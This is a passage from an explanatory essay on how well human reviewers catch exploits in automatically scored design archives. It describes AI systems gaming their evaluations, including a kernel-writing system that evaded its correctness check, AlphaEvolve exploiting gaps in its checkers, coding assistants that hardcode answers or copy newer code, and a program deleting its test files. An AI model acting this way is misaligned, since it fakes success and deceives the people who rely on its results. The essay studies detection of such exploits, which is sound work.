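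The planner can then pick a row and look at its layouts and their scores. Gaier and colleagues found that layouts with the same amount of open area held very different numbers of apartments. More apartments meant worse ventilation, and the layouts ranged from a few thick buildings to several small ones.

Flattening the cube also hides designs. With ten intervals per feature, the cube could hold 1,000 layouts, but each flat map could show only 100. A single overrated layout could hide nine sound ones in a flat map. Unlike the bracket that MAP-Elites deleted, the hidden layouts are still in the cube, but the planner has to know that they are worth looking for.

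The researchers browsed this archive themselves. They do not report that any architect or planner chose a layout from it, or that anyone built one.

Other projects change what the user does with an archive. In AI4Europe's *Constrained Map-Elites*, the user's picks steer the search. *Generative Design through Quality-Diversity Data Synthesis and Language Models* (2024), a follow-up from Autodesk Research, uses an archive to train a language model that produces site layouts from a written description. The user of that system doesn't have to browse the archive, so wrong scores could enter the training data without anyone seeing the designs with those scores.

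### By eye first, by numbers second

Gaier and colleagues write that people typically judge designs visually and examine performance only once they have a set of interesting, varied candidates. They also write that designers rarely use a generated solution without modifying it. They have experience with such projects, but their paper gives no observations to support either claim.

If they are right, planners can catch odd shapes early. For example, the ventilation measure in the housing study depends on the distance from a room to a window, so as the paper describes it, a window facing a gap one tile wide scores as well as one facing a garden. A planner who looks at the plan can see the gap and reject the layout before being swayed by its score. Looking at the plan first could also lead them to reject an unusual layout that works.

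In the housing study, a surrogate model predicted the site noise, and a planner cannot tell from a drawing whether a prediction is wrong. The model was trained on simulations of apartment complexes that customers had designed by hand. It may be less accurate for layouts from an evolutionary search, which may be quite different. The planner turns to the scores only after narrowing the layouts to a few they already like, so an overly favorable noise prediction could decide the choice. Gaier and colleagues do not report simulating the noise of the final layouts to check the predictions.

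The colored maps make the order somewhat less clear, because the user sees the layout and its score at the same time, with darker colors showing better scores.

If an architect moves a building after choosing a plan, the old scores no longer apply, and recalculating them with the same program repeats any error in that program. But while modifying the plan, the architect also spends much more time with it than anyone spends on a thumbnail, and may notice something they missed at first.

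### What designers did when researchers watched

The closest evidence on practicing designers comes from a group centered on Penn State University. In *Optimization in Parametric Design Thinking*, Bunt, Berdanier and Brown (2024) asked ten graduate students and nine building professionals to design an atrium for a fictional client in the southwestern United States. Participants had to consider its appearance and two of three measures (daylight, solar radiation and structural stiffness). They built their own models and could use any optimizer, while the researchers recorded their screens and eye movements.

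One participant noticed that two variables made the atrium flatten and disappear when the optimizer moved toward certain solutions. The paper doesn't say which score rewarded this, but it may have been daylight, since a missing roof lets in plenty of it. The participant repaired the model and reran the optimizer several times before letting it complete a full search. This shows a person catching a bad result by eye, though this one was easy to see.

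Some participants never reviewed the final options and took the first one by default. A few adjusted the "best" design to meet a qualitative goal. Two did not use an optimizer, and one of them preferred to check the values by hand to keep control of the design. The study had 19 participants, so it can show that these habits exist but not how common they are.

An earlier paper on ten students, probably the same ten, somewhat supports the idea that architects look first. Bunt, Berdanier and Brown (2023), in *Optimization Strategies of Architecture and Engineering Graduate Students*, found that the architecture students tended to turn to numerical feedback later than the engineering students, often after settling the main geometry, and to run the optimizer less often. However, the architecture student with the most professional experience connected the model to the scores earlier than anyone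 else and spent the longest on the results. One student from each discipline never reviewed the results.

Checking the results also seems to be hard work. *Comparing optimisation strategies of building design students and expert practitioners across subtasks* (2026) reports an eye-tracking study of another atrium task, possibly with some of the same participants. Measures that approximate mental effort were highest when people first built their models and when they reviewed the optimizer's results. Experts averaged lower than students on these measures, which may mean that experience makes the information easier to process.

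*Design performance and designer preference in an interactive, data-driven conceptual building design* (2020) describes a study of 34 people who got live feedback on structure and energy use while they designed a building. The feedback tended to improve the simulated performance of their designs, but they often preferred more flexibility than automated optimization allows. The feedback came from surrogate models, so it is uncertain how much of the improvement would carry over to a real building.

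These studies describe how people work with optimizers but do not establish whether participants noticed wrong scores. The 2023 paper also explicitly leaves out the quality of the final designs.

### City blocks and concrete shells

Other teams have built archives for planners and engineers but have not yet tested how these users choose from them. *ARCH-Elites* (Galanos, Liapis and colleagues, 2021) rearranged the buildings around the Harvard and MIT campuses. The fitness function was density, the total floor area divided by the area of the plot. The two features were the share of open space calm enough to sit in during a storm and the area where the storm wind exceeds 15 meters per second, which is dangerous to pedestrians. The search started from the real layout, swapped buildings between parts of the site and changed their heights. The team used a surrogate model to predict the wind, so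 they could evaluate 4,000 layouts in a few hours, whereas a single full study of wind comfort takes about a week.

The densest evolved layouts were over 19% denser than the existing neighborhood at Harvard and over 8% denser at MIT, but 97% of the evolved layouts at Harvard and 96% at MIT had a larger dangerous area than the existing neighborhood. At Harvard, the dangerous area averaged 2,303 square meters, compared with 218 in the existing neighborhood. This is partly intentional, because an archive with danger as a feature is supposed to include dangerous layouts. A planner can look only at the safe end of the map, provided that the surrogate has placed the right layouts there.

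If the surrogate underestimates the wind, it puts a dangerous layout in a bin for safe ones, where layouts are compared only on density. If making a layout safe requires giving up some floor area, the misplaced layout can beat the safe ones because it has not given up that area. An exploit can therefore come from an error in a feature even when the fitness score is correct, and planners cannot see wind tunnels in a plan as they can see a blocked window. Galanos and colleagues suggest that the maps could inspire designers, but they do not report that any planner chose a layout or that anyone built one.

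Engineers from the firm AKT II took part in *Design Space Exploration of Shell Structures Using Quality Diversity Algorithms* (Sfikas, Liapis and colleagues, 2023), a study of shells, which are thin curved structures such as concrete vaults. The program sorted shells into a map of 16 by 16 bins, using features that described how the heights of points on the shell varied. The fitness function rewarded low elastic energy, meaning that the shell deforms little under load. The program kept shells that sagged more than a set limit, 5 or 6 centimeters, in a separate archive so that the search could still use them.

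On the most complex shell, designs that met the limit filled 67% of the map. An ordinary optimizer's final population filled less than 1%, and its best shell was less stiff. The engineer sees all the shells side by side in Rhino, a common modeling program, with the stiffest in yellow.

The team began with a simple square shell because engineers already largely knew which forms would do well, so they could check the map against that knowledge. On the complex shell, the best results were in the more symmetric part of the map, as an engineer would expect, but Sfikas and colleagues write that engineers often cannot easily guess the best range of solutions for such problems. The only load in the complex test was the shell's own weight, so a yellow shell might do badly under snow, and its color would not show this. The paper leaves tests in professional practice to future work and does not report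 that anyone built one of the shells.

### An office that Autodesk built

Project Discover resulted in a built office, although it used a multi-objective genetic algorithm and not an illumination algorithm. The Living, a design studio owned by Autodesk, planned Autodesk's Toronto office for up to 300 people. It first surveyed the staff about whom they worked with, which amenities they wanted nearby and what conditions they liked.

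The program divided the floors into 15 neighborhoods with three adjustable numbers each. It evolved 10,000 layouts, in 100 generations of 100, over five days on one laptop. It scored each layout on six measures: closeness to preferred colleagues and amenities, fit with each team's work style, "buzz", productivity, daylight and views outside. Existing software could calculate only daylight, so the team wrote the other five measures. They left beauty for later because they had no way to quantify it.

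Nagy and colleagues describe studying which layouts descended from which, clusters of similar layouts, and plots of one score against another before selecting a smaller set for manual analysis. This is roughly the reverse of judging by eye first, even though two of them, Stoddart and Villaggi, later worked on T-DominO. Perhaps 10,000 layouts are too many to look at, while a map with one design per bin is small enough to browse.

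Builder's *Autodesk MaRS Office* reports that The Living showed Autodesk's stakeholders ten layouts with their scores. The team chose one as a baseline, adjusted it after late feedback from employees and selected the finishes. The stakeholders saw only one in every thousand layouts, and their options depended on how the designers had filtered the full set.

David Benjamin, who founded The Living, argued that the data could improve the debate about trade-offs. That is plausible, but these accounts are not independent, because Autodesk was the client, owned the design studio and sold design software. Autodesk's *Hands-on with Project Rediscover* (2020) proposes monitoring the finished office and surveying its users to improve the scoring. It gives no results from this, so it remains unclear whether the desks predicted to be quiet are quiet in use.

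### Errors that balance does not remove

T-DominO protects the designer from layouts that sacrifice one objective for another, but it protects less against errors in the objectives themselves. Suppose (5, 5) is the current elite among the four earlier layouts, and a challenger arrives whose accurate scores would be only 3 for daylight and 3 for quiet. The challenger counts as a fifth anchor point.

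| Reported marks of the challenger | Its T-DominO score | Score of (5, 5) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3), both correct | 4 | 16 | (5, 5) |
| (100, 3), daylight wrong | 10 | 12 | (5, 5) |
| (8, 8), both wrong | 16 | 9 | Challenger |

An absurd 100 for daylight counts for no more than a 9 would, and the poor mark for quiet keeps the challenger's score down. But this protection is narrow. If the challenger deserved a 4 for quiet, the error in daylight alone would let it win by 15 to 12. When one error raises both marks, the challenger looks balanced and wins easily.

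Objectives can share an error when they depend on the same model. If the plan of a housing site leaves out a warehouse next door, apartments along that edge would seem to have good ventilation and plenty of clearance, and T-DominO would reward them for doing well on both. The layout would also look sensible to the planner, because the warehouse is missing from the image too.

*SceneDesigner3D* (Yeshwanth and Dai, 2026), a recent system for arranging furniture, combines its scores in a similar way. It calculates a room's fitness by multiplying three scores and taking the cube root, so a room has to do well on all three. One score comes from geometric measurements, such as whether people can walk around. The other two come from a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images as well as text, which compares pictures of the room with the previous version and also gives it absolute marks.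 If an error by the model doubles both of its scores, the fitness rises by 59%, compared with 26% if it doubles only one. The system uses a MAP-Elites archive during the search but outputs only the three rooms with the highest fitness. If the model had underrated a better room elsewhere in the archive, a user would not be able to choose it.

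## Does human review catch exploits?

Human review catches some exploits, but no experiment seems to have measured how many it catches in a quality-diversity archive. The evidence is indirect and consists of stories about exploits that researchers noticed, incidents in which outsiders checked published results, and studies in which programmers judged AI-written code. It gives a fair idea of which flaws people notice, but not of how many they miss.

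### What gave past exploits away

For judging human review, the most useful way to sort the stories that Lehman and colleagues collected is by what gave the exploit away.

| What gave it away | What the search was for | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| The object itself | A system of lenses | A design with one lens over 20 meters thick |
| The object itself | The layers of rock under a site | Chaotic piles of angular rocks |
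| Its behavior | Creatures that jump | Tall creatures that somersault without jumping |
| Its score | Software that brakes a landing aircraft | A force so large that the simulator recorded it as zero |
| Analysis | Networks that learn which food is poisonous | Networks that ignore the food and alternate their answers |

The lens design met every formal requirement and performed twice as well as the best designs from an earlier paper, but it was impractically thick because nobody had set a limit on thickness. A person who sees the dimensions can quickly reject such a design, although an archive that shows every design as a thumbnail of the same size could hide the problem.

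Judging the rock layers required more knowledge. The search used a standard fitness function from geology to infer what lay underground from the echoes of controlled explosions. The high scores delighted the experimenters, but an expert who looked at the layers said that nobody with even slight experience of seismic data could accept them.

Peter Krcah, who bred the jumping creatures, had already fixed one exploit. His first fitness function measured how high a creature's center of gravity rose, and some creatures scored well by being tall and standing still. He then measured how high the block that started lowest rose off the ground, and some creatures scored almost ten times better than before. When he watched them, he saw a heavy head on a long pole, which toppled over and swung its foot into the air. A still picture of this strange creature would not have shown that it never jumped.

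Robert Feldt expected the aircraft brake problem to be hard, so he became suspicious when nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. The evolved software was producing forces too large for the computer to store, and these numbers rolled over to zero. The simulator then calculated that the aircraft and pilot were under no stress, which earned a perfect score. Feldt's suspicion depended on knowing roughly how difficult the task was, which a designer exploring an unfamiliar problem may not know.

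The food networks scored well although they had almost no connections and ignored most of what they sensed. This puzzled the researchers, who investigated and found that their program always alternated food and poison, so a network could succeed by eating every other item. If the networks had looked more normal, the team might never have checked, because the scores and choices were correct.

In another story, a program-repair system called GenProg had to make a faulty program's output match the correct output, which the researchers had stored in files. One candidate program deleted the files, and because of how the test worked, every program tested after that got a perfect score. The researchers noticed the problem when they inspected the programs by hand and found that they were still broken. An exploit like this would be especially harmful in an archive, because it also corrupts the scores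 of solutions that did nothing unusual.

All these stories come from people who discovered the exploit, since researchers could not submit one they never noticed. Lehman and colleagues also chose 32 stories from 90 submissions for what they call a "greatest hits" collection, which probably favors obvious and amusing failures over dull ones. The collection is good evidence that people can catch exploits of many kinds, but it cannot be used to estimate what share they catch.

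Catching one exploit also doesn't mean the next result is sound. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists corrected their model and tried again, but the new results broke a different law of physics, and they ended the collaboration.

### Two surprises from MAP-Elites

Two well-known cases come from MAP-Elites. In the first, it searched for gaits for a six-legged robot, with speed as the fitness function and six features, the share of time that each foot touched the ground. The researchers assumed that the bin for gaits in which no foot touched the ground would stay empty. When MAP-Elites filled it, they watched a video and saw the robot on its back, walking on its elbows with its feet in the air.

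The measurements were correct, but they counted contact by the feet and not by the elbows, and they left out the first few tenths of a second, before the robot had settled into its gait. The researchers needed the video to see how the robot was moving, because its speed and the six percentages didn't show this.

However, the researchers knew which video to watch because the map had a filled bin that they expected to be empty. A search for only the fastest gait would not have given them this warning. The warning works only where someone firmly expects a bin to be empty. If the robot had used its elbows on one side and its feet on the other, the gait would have landed in a bin that nobody expected to be empty, and with thousands of gaits in the map, the researchers might not have watched that one.

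MAP-Elites produced a similar surprise with a robot arm whose gripper the experimenters had disabled. The arm hit a small box in a way that forced the gripper's fingers open, then carried the box to a broad range of positions. The experimenters had expected it to push the box around clumsily. Here too, they could not have told from the list of positions reached how the arm had moved the box.

In a second well-known case, from 2015, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune used MAP-Elites to create images for a neural network that classifies photographs. Each type of object, such as a school bus, had its own bin, and an image's fitness was the network's confidence that it showed that object. The network was more than 99% confident about many images that people could not recognize. Some looked like static and others like abstract patterns, including one of yellow and black stripes that the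 network classified as a school bus.

These images are unusually easy for people to review. Everyone knows what a school bus looks like, and the image is the whole product, so reviewers have no hidden properties to test. A person could reject hundreds of these elites in a few minutes. Review is harder for a bicycle shell, whose drag is invisible, or for a gait that the archive shows only as a colored square.

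As with elbow walking, whether these images are exploits depends on the aim. An abstract pattern that is useless as a picture of a prison cell may still be good art. Lehman and colleagues describe a related system, the Innovation Engine, which also evolves images for many goals at once and uses neural networks to evaluate them. People can recognize what many of its images show. Its creators entered a selection of them in a juried student art exhibition that accepted 35.5% of submissions, and it was accepted and won an award.

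### When a sound solution looks like cheating

People can also reject a good solution because it looks too good to be true. Babak Hodjat was testing an evolutionary system on a multiplexer, a component that picks one of several input signals and passes it on. The system found a solution with so few rules that it seemed impossible, and the experimenters expected to find that it was exploiting a bug in the fitness calculation.

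The solution gave the right answer when tested on every possible input. Further examination showed that it relied on the order in which the software evaluated the rules, and so needed fewer rules than a person would have written.

Hodjat's team could settle the matter because a multiplexer has a limited number of possible inputs. One with four signals and two lines to choose among them has only 2⁶, or 64. If the team had trusted their intuition, they would have discarded a correct and unusually compact solution. The conditions that a wing or a housing block might face cannot all be listed, so a designer with the same suspicion would have to rely on a sample of them or on judgment.

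### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, an exploit got past a research team and reached the public. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, published a system that writes programs for graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes how a user supplies an operation written in PyTorch, a popular programming library, and language models translate it into a CUDA kernel, a small program that runs directly on an Nvidia chip. The system then repeatedly prompts language models for faster versions, shows them earlier successes and keeps the kernels that work.

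The company also released an archive of about 30,000 kernels, 17,481 of which had passed the system's correctness test. The archive stores past results, from which the system takes examples for new tasks. Unlike a MAP-Elites grid, it has no bins defined by features and no rule that a kernel must beat the elite in its bin. But as with a grid, the user receives a large collection of automatically scored solutions and has to decide which to trust.

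#### What Sakana checked

The automatic test ran each kernel and counted it as correct if its output matched that of the original PyTorch operation within a small tolerance. The report also says the team checked the top kernels for accuracy on a range of inputs and for trivial or exploitative code. However, the surviving text is a revision that already discusses the exploit, and it does not specify whether the team did this check before the release. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that careful inspection failed or that there was none.

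#### What alerted readers

Users soon tried the kernels, and one measured a threefold slowdown where Sakana had promised a large speedup, according to the news report *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that the company's code was subtly wrong. Beyer added that two benchmark runs had given very different results, which should have made the team stop and think.

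Sakana acknowledged the problem within days. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, quotes its explanation that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which sometimes let it avoid the correctness check. The company's first statement, also quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), said this happened in "a number of cases". The revised report changes this to a small percentage of cases, but neither document gives a count.

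The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update of the set of tasks that Sakana used, describes a similar exploit. A kernel does no calculation, but the testing program reads the kernel's output from memory that still holds the correct answer from the original operation. The kernel passes and appears extremely fast.

Readers could spot the warning signs without first understanding the exploit. They needed to run the kernels and notice that two measurements of the same thing disagreed, which was possible because the kernels had been published. A designer who works alone with a private archive does not have thousands of outside readers to check it.

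#### What changed by September

Sakana made its evaluation more robust after the incident. In September 2025, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues) tested kernels under several starting conditions and input settings, whereas the old benchmark used one input configuration per task. The paper also used language models to look for likely errors before running a kernel on a chip. Three such checkers, each for a different type of error, were right 73% to 82% of the time on small balanced sets of kernels, where guessing would be right about half the time. They are useful for filtering out bad kernels but not accurate enough to replace the test on the chip.

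The paper also reports that the loopholes inflated measured speedups. When the team ran its new system on 200 of the old tasks, the average kernel seemed to be 3.13 times as fast as PyTorch. When it excluded the tasks with known flaws, the average fell to 1.49 times. Some individual kernels had fake speedups of 50 to 120 times.

Many of these tasks had a flaw that no reader would spot from the score. The Stanford lab mentions, for example, tasks that average the output of a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into fractions that add up to 1. The average of four such fractions is always 0.25, so a kernel can skip the calculation, return 0.25 and be correct every time. Testing on more inputs would not expose this shortcut, so someone has to notice that the task itself is pointless.

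Sakana's revised report from February still lists a kernel with a 112-fold speedup on one task. That is within the range of the fake speedups, though the September paper does not establish that this one was fake. If it was, it stayed in the report despite the public criticism and the revision.

### Loopholes in mathematics

Mathematicians had the same problem with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models write and improve programs that search for mathematical objects. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried it on 67 problems. Their paper, *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, describes a "cheating phenomenon" in which the system exploited gaps in the code that checked its answers.

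One gap came from checking a rule at only some points. Suppose a function has to be positive everywhere, but the checker tests only whole numbers. A search can then find a function that is positive at 1, 2 and 3 but falls below zero between them. A reviewer could see this in a sufficiently detailed graph, but not in a table of the tested values.

In another example, AlphaEvolve had to look for a convex polygon in which every vertex has four other vertices at the same distance from it. The mathematician Paul Erdős had asked whether such a polygon exists. A member of the team writes in *math discovery at scale* that the first version of the checker accepted distances that were only approximately equal. Suppose eight vertices form two clusters of four, with the clusters 1 unit apart and each 0.0001 units across. From any vertex, the four in the other cluster are almost exactly the same distance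 away. A checker that tolerates small differences would accept this shape, but it doesn't answer Erdős's question because the distances aren't equal.

A person who plotted this polygon would see what looks like a single line and immediately be suspicious. The team changed the scoring to penalize very short sides by dividing a vertex's error by the square of the shortest side, so a side of 0.0001 would multiply the error by 100 million. With the new scoring, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex has three others at the same distance from it, but none with four.

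The team anticipated a similar trick in a problem about infinitely long cylinders that must all touch each other. Two nearly parallel cylinders can appear to touch so far away that rounding errors hide the gap between them, so the checker accepted only contacts inside a cube with sides of length 100.

These mathematicians had strong advantages as reviewers because they knew what a real solution would look like and had written the checker themselves. For some results they could also obtain a proof, which removes the doubt. In one case they had another AI system turn a proof into a form that a computer could verify. But the paper doesn't report how many exploits the team found or how long they took to find them.

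### What four maintainers accepted and rejected

The best measurements of human review concern ordinary software. In a March 2026 study, four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes become part of an open-source project, judged 296 code changes that AI models had written for their projects. Each change was meant to fix a real problem from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that marks solutions automatically by running tests.

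The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI model had written a change. They could accept it or request improvements and give a reason. For the main comparison, they reviewed only AI-written changes that had passed the tests, and the researchers counted every change that failed as a rejection.

As a baseline, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of them. A rejection therefore does not always mean that the work is bad. Maintainers disagree with each other, and standards change.

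To correct for this, the researchers divided each approval rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%. After this adjustment, scores based on the maintainers' decisions were on average 24 percentage points lower than scores from the automatic tests, compared with 35 points lower without it. Even allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency, about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

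The study covers only three projects and 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The AI models had one attempt and could not respond to criticism, as a human programmer normally would. The maintainers worked without some of their usual automatic tools. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. But the gap is so large that the maintainers were very likely finding something the tests did not measure.

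#### Why a rejection is not a detection

The maintainers often rejected changes for reasons other than exploits. Some changes had wordy code or ignored the project's conventions, and others broke a different part of the program. The category closest to an exploit is a failure of core functionality, in which the change passes the tests without properly fixing the problem. Even this category includes honest mistakes, since a model may misunderstand the problem and write a fix that happens to pass, without exploiting any particular gap in the tests.

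A reviewer's overall rejection rate does not measure how well they detect exploits. Suppose an archive contains 100 designs, of which 10 are exploits. A reviewer who rejects half the designs by tossing a coin will reject about 5 exploits and 45 sound designs without detecting any exploits. A careful reviewer might also reject 50 designs, but 9 of them would be exploits.

To tell these reviewers apart, an experimenter has to know beforehand which designs are exploits. The experimenter could plant known exploits in an archive, ask reviewers to choose designs and explain their choices, and count the exploits they accept and the sound designs they mistake for exploits. The study of maintainers had no planted exploits, so it provides no detection rate.

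Whether a designer rejects a solution because of an exploit or for another reason may not matter for their immediate purpose. If an architect rejects a layout because it is ugly, and its noise score is also false, the building avoids that error. But the architect has learned nothing about the noise model, and the next layout they like may have the same false score.

### Which exploits people find hard to judge

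*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) gives some evidence about which types of exploit by AI coding assistants cause trouble. Its dataset, TRACE, contains 517 conversations in which an assistant works on a programming task. In 268 of them, the assistant exploits the way its success is measured. An AI model wrote all the conversations, following a list of 54 kinds of exploit.

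Three software engineers then reviewed the conversations. They recorded whether each one contained an exploit, what kind it was, how realistic it seemed and how hard it was to detect. Their agreement on whether there was an exploit had a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They rated the difficulty of detection at 2.5 out of 5 on average.

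The engineers accepted about 81% of the samples for the dataset. They rejected more of them when the supposed exploit was a matter of interpretation. Two kinds stood out:

- **Runtime manipulation** changes the conditions under which a program runs. For example, a program may store the expected answers in advance and look them up during the test.
- **Complexity gaming** produces code that passes but is needlessly inefficient or convoluted, such as a slow method where a fast one is readily available.

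An inefficient program is hard to judge because it may be an attempt to satisfy a measure with little effort, or it may just be bad code. By contrast, an assistant that deletes a failing test leaves a clear trace. In design, a housing layout with a window facing a narrow gap is similarly hard to judge, since it may be exploiting the ventilation score or may be an ordinary weak layout that happens to score well.

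The engineers were rejecting samples from a dataset, and a rejected sample might be unrealistic or fail to match its label, so the rejection figures do not measure how many exploits people missed. The process also favored exploits that people can detect, because an automatic filter checked samples for detectability before the engineers saw them. Deshpande and colleagues report that people did well with both obvious and subtle exploits, but human annotations also supplied the correct answers, so the dataset cannot reveal an exploit that every annotator overlooked.

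The best AI model tested as a reviewer in the same study scored 45% when it examined conversations one at a time and 63% when it compared several. Models also identified the type of exploit better when most of the conversations in a group were clean. An archive likewise lets a person compare neighboring designs, and one odd design may stand out among sound ones. But if the same exploit raises scores all over the map, a design that uses it will have few sound neighbors for comparison. Whether people benefit from comparison as these models did remains untested.

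### What a reviewer needs

In the cases above, people had the best chance of catching a flaw when they could see it in something they inspected and knew enough to recognize it. Neither condition is enough alone. The rock layers were in plain view, but it took a geological expert to see that they were absurd. An engineer looking at a map of bicycle shells may see a weak panel that a graphic designer would miss, but neither can see an error in a surrogate's drag estimate, whatever their expertise.

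Seeing how a solution behaves helps reviewers catch exploits when the final object looks normal. Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to look at their simulated solutions regularly instead of relying on fitness scores. For a robot, reviewers can watch a video. For a shell, they could look at a picture of the simulated airflow, and for software, they could read a record of what the AI model did while it worked.

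NIST, the US standards agency, gives an example from the same benchmark the maintainers' study used. The benchmark's problems are old, so newer versions of each project already contain the solution. NIST's AI center let models use the internet to install software they needed. The center then used an automatic tool to analyze the records of their work and found that some had looked up the newer code. A maintainer who saw only the finished change might reasonably have approved it, because a copied solution can be excellent code. The exploit was in how the model obtained it. The copy may be fine if the purpose is to fix the program, but it doesn't show that the model can solve such problems.

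An independent test can expose an exploit even if the reviewer doesn't understand how the exploit works. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab recommends comparing a kernel's speed with the physical limit of the chip. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can do at most about 990 trillion operations per second, so the multiplication takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. If a kernel appears to finish sooner, either it didn't do all the work or the timing is wrong. An aerodynamics engineer could probably calculate a similar lower limit on a shell's drag from its surface area and speed, then automatically check every design in the archive against it.

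The limit catches only extreme cases, so a kernel that cheats but reports a plausible time will pass. The lab warns that new exploits keep appearing after it fixes the old ones, and that they are often harder to detect. It therefore still recommends carefully inspecting anything with a high score.

A test also stops being independent once the search can adapt to it. Charles Ofria, who studies evolution in populations of small computer programs, wanted to remove every mutant that copied itself faster than its parent. He tested the mutants in a separate environment, always with the same inputs. The programs evolved to recognize those inputs and stop copying themselves during the test. Ofria then varied the inputs, but performing certain tasks sped up copying, and some programs began to perform those tasks only part of the time. A program that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing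 the test. He solved the problem by tracking how fast each lineage copied itself in the main environment.

A designer who reviews a finished archive has an advantage over Ofria's test, because the search has had no chance to adapt to that person's judgment. A second simulator that the search has never used has the same advantage, as long as it doesn't share the first one's flaw. Someone still has to choose which designs to test, and in an archive of thousands, most will never be rechecked.

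## How does the work of reviewing grow with the archive, and what reduces it?

The time needed to check every design in an archive grows in proportion to the number of filled bins, and each added feature multiplies the number of bins. Choosing one design and checking it well takes much less time, and the risk that it is an exploit does not depend directly on the size of the archive. Filters and grouping also shorten the review, but they can hide exploits. Nobody seems to have measured how long designers take to review a quality-diversity archive, so any estimate has to combine arithmetic with results from experiments on similar tasks.

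### Each feature multiplies the bins

If each of d features is divided into k intervals, the grid has kᵈ bins. With ten intervals per feature, two features make 100 bins, three make 1,000 and four make 10,000. Doubling the number of intervals per feature in a two-feature grid quadruples the number of bins.

*From Metrics to Meaning* (2024) describes how design tools can present the elites directly to the designer as candidates. Suppose the designer looks at each one for 30 seconds, long enough to see its shape and a few scores but not to test anything.

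| What the designer reviews | Designs | Time at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| Ten prototypes | 10 | 5 minutes |
| The airfoil map from the SAIL experiments | 577 | 4.8 hours |
| The gaits of the six-legged robot | 10,670 | 89 hours |
| An imaginary map of 250 by 250 bins, all filled | 62,500 | 521 hours |

The last review would take 13 weeks at 40 hours a week. The imaginary map divides each feature ten times as finely as the airfoil map, so it has 100 times as many bins, but many neighboring designs would look almost the same.

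A designer can also limit the number of bins from the start. Gaier and colleagues mention that bins with more complex shapes than squares allow precise control over their number. *Creative Discovery using QD Search* (2023) similarly groups line drawings with k-means, a method that sorts designs into a chosen number of groups by their distance from each group's center. The number of groups then doesn't grow when the drawings are described by more properties.

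Larger bins shorten the review, but they give each design more competitors, so the program deletes more designs. A grid of 5 by 5 bins takes only 12.5 minutes to review, but each bin covers the same area as 25 bins in the airfoil map. An exploit that wins one of those 25 small bins leaves the sound designs in the other 24 in place, but in the coarse grid it replaces them all. Flattening the maps, as in the housing study, shortens the review without deleting anything.

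### Auditing the archive or vetting one design

An audit is an attempt to find every exploit in the archive. It is necessary when other people or programs will use the whole archive, for example to train a language model. An architect who will build only one layout has the easier task of vetting that layout.

A simple model shows how different these tasks are. It needs three numbers:

- q is the share of designs that are exploits.
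- β is the chance that the reviewer accepts an exploit.
- α is the chance that the reviewer rejects a sound design.

The examples use illustrative values of q = 0.05, β = 0.3 and α = 0.1, because nobody has measured these quantities for an archive. The model also assumes that exploits occur independently of one another and that missing one does not make the reviewer more likely to miss another.

In an audit, each design has a chance of qβ, or 1.5%, of being an exploit that the reviewer misses. The chance of missing at least one among n designs is

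1 − (1 − qβ)ⁿ

The chance that the reviewer misses at least one exploit rises from 14% with ten designs to 50% with 46 and 99.98% with 577 airfoils. On average, the archive of 577 would contain 29 exploits, of which the reviewer would catch 20 and miss 9. The reviewer would also reject about 55 sound designs. To reduce the chance of missing any exploit in the whole airfoil map to 5%, the reviewer's miss rate would have to fall to about one exploit in 560.

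Vetting has a much better chance of success. If the designer picks at random from the designs that pass review, the chance that the pick is an exploit is

qβ / (qβ + (1 − q)(1 − α))

The numerator is the share of all designs that are exploits and pass, and the denominator is the share that pass for any reason. With the assumed values, the result is 0.015 / 0.87, or about 1.7%. The formula does not include the number of designs, so the risk is the same for an archive of 100 or 100,000 if q, β and α stay the same.

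The reviewer's contribution is easier to see in odds. Before the review, there is one exploit for every 19 sound designs. The reviewer lets through 30% of the exploits and 90% of the sound designs, which cuts the odds of an exploit to a third, or one for every 57 sound designs.

The same reviewer gives much less protection if the designer starts with a shortlist sorted by score. Exploits have high scores by definition, so they are likely to be near the top. Suppose half of the 20 highest-scoring designs are exploits. The odds that a design is an exploit are one to one before the review and one to three after it, so a random pick from the designs that pass has a 25% chance of being an exploit. The risk may be higher if the designer picks the highest-scoring design that passes.

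The audit result depends heavily on the independence assumption. MAP-Elites makes new designs by changing copies of old ones, so a flaw can spread through the archive. Suppose all 29 exploits share one flaw, and the reviewer either recognizes it everywhere or never does. The chance of missing at least one exploit then falls to 30%, but a reviewer who misses one leaves all 29 in the archive. The vetting risk stays at about 1.7%.

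If two reviews of the archive are independent, an exploit has a 9% chance of passing both, but the chance that at least one of the airfoils does so is still 93%. The reviews may not be independent. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, tested whether repeated searches are independent by asking people to look for a letter T among Ls and showing them each display twice. If people miss 10% of the targets each time, they should miss 1% both times if the misses are random, and 10% if they always miss the same targets.

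The misses were almost entirely random when the letters were easy to see, but people tended to miss the same ones again when the letters were hard to distinguish from a noisy background. A second look at an archive may therefore catch a visible flaw that the reviewer overlooked, but it is less useful for a subtle flaw and does not help at all with a false drag prediction.

### People miss more when flaws are rare

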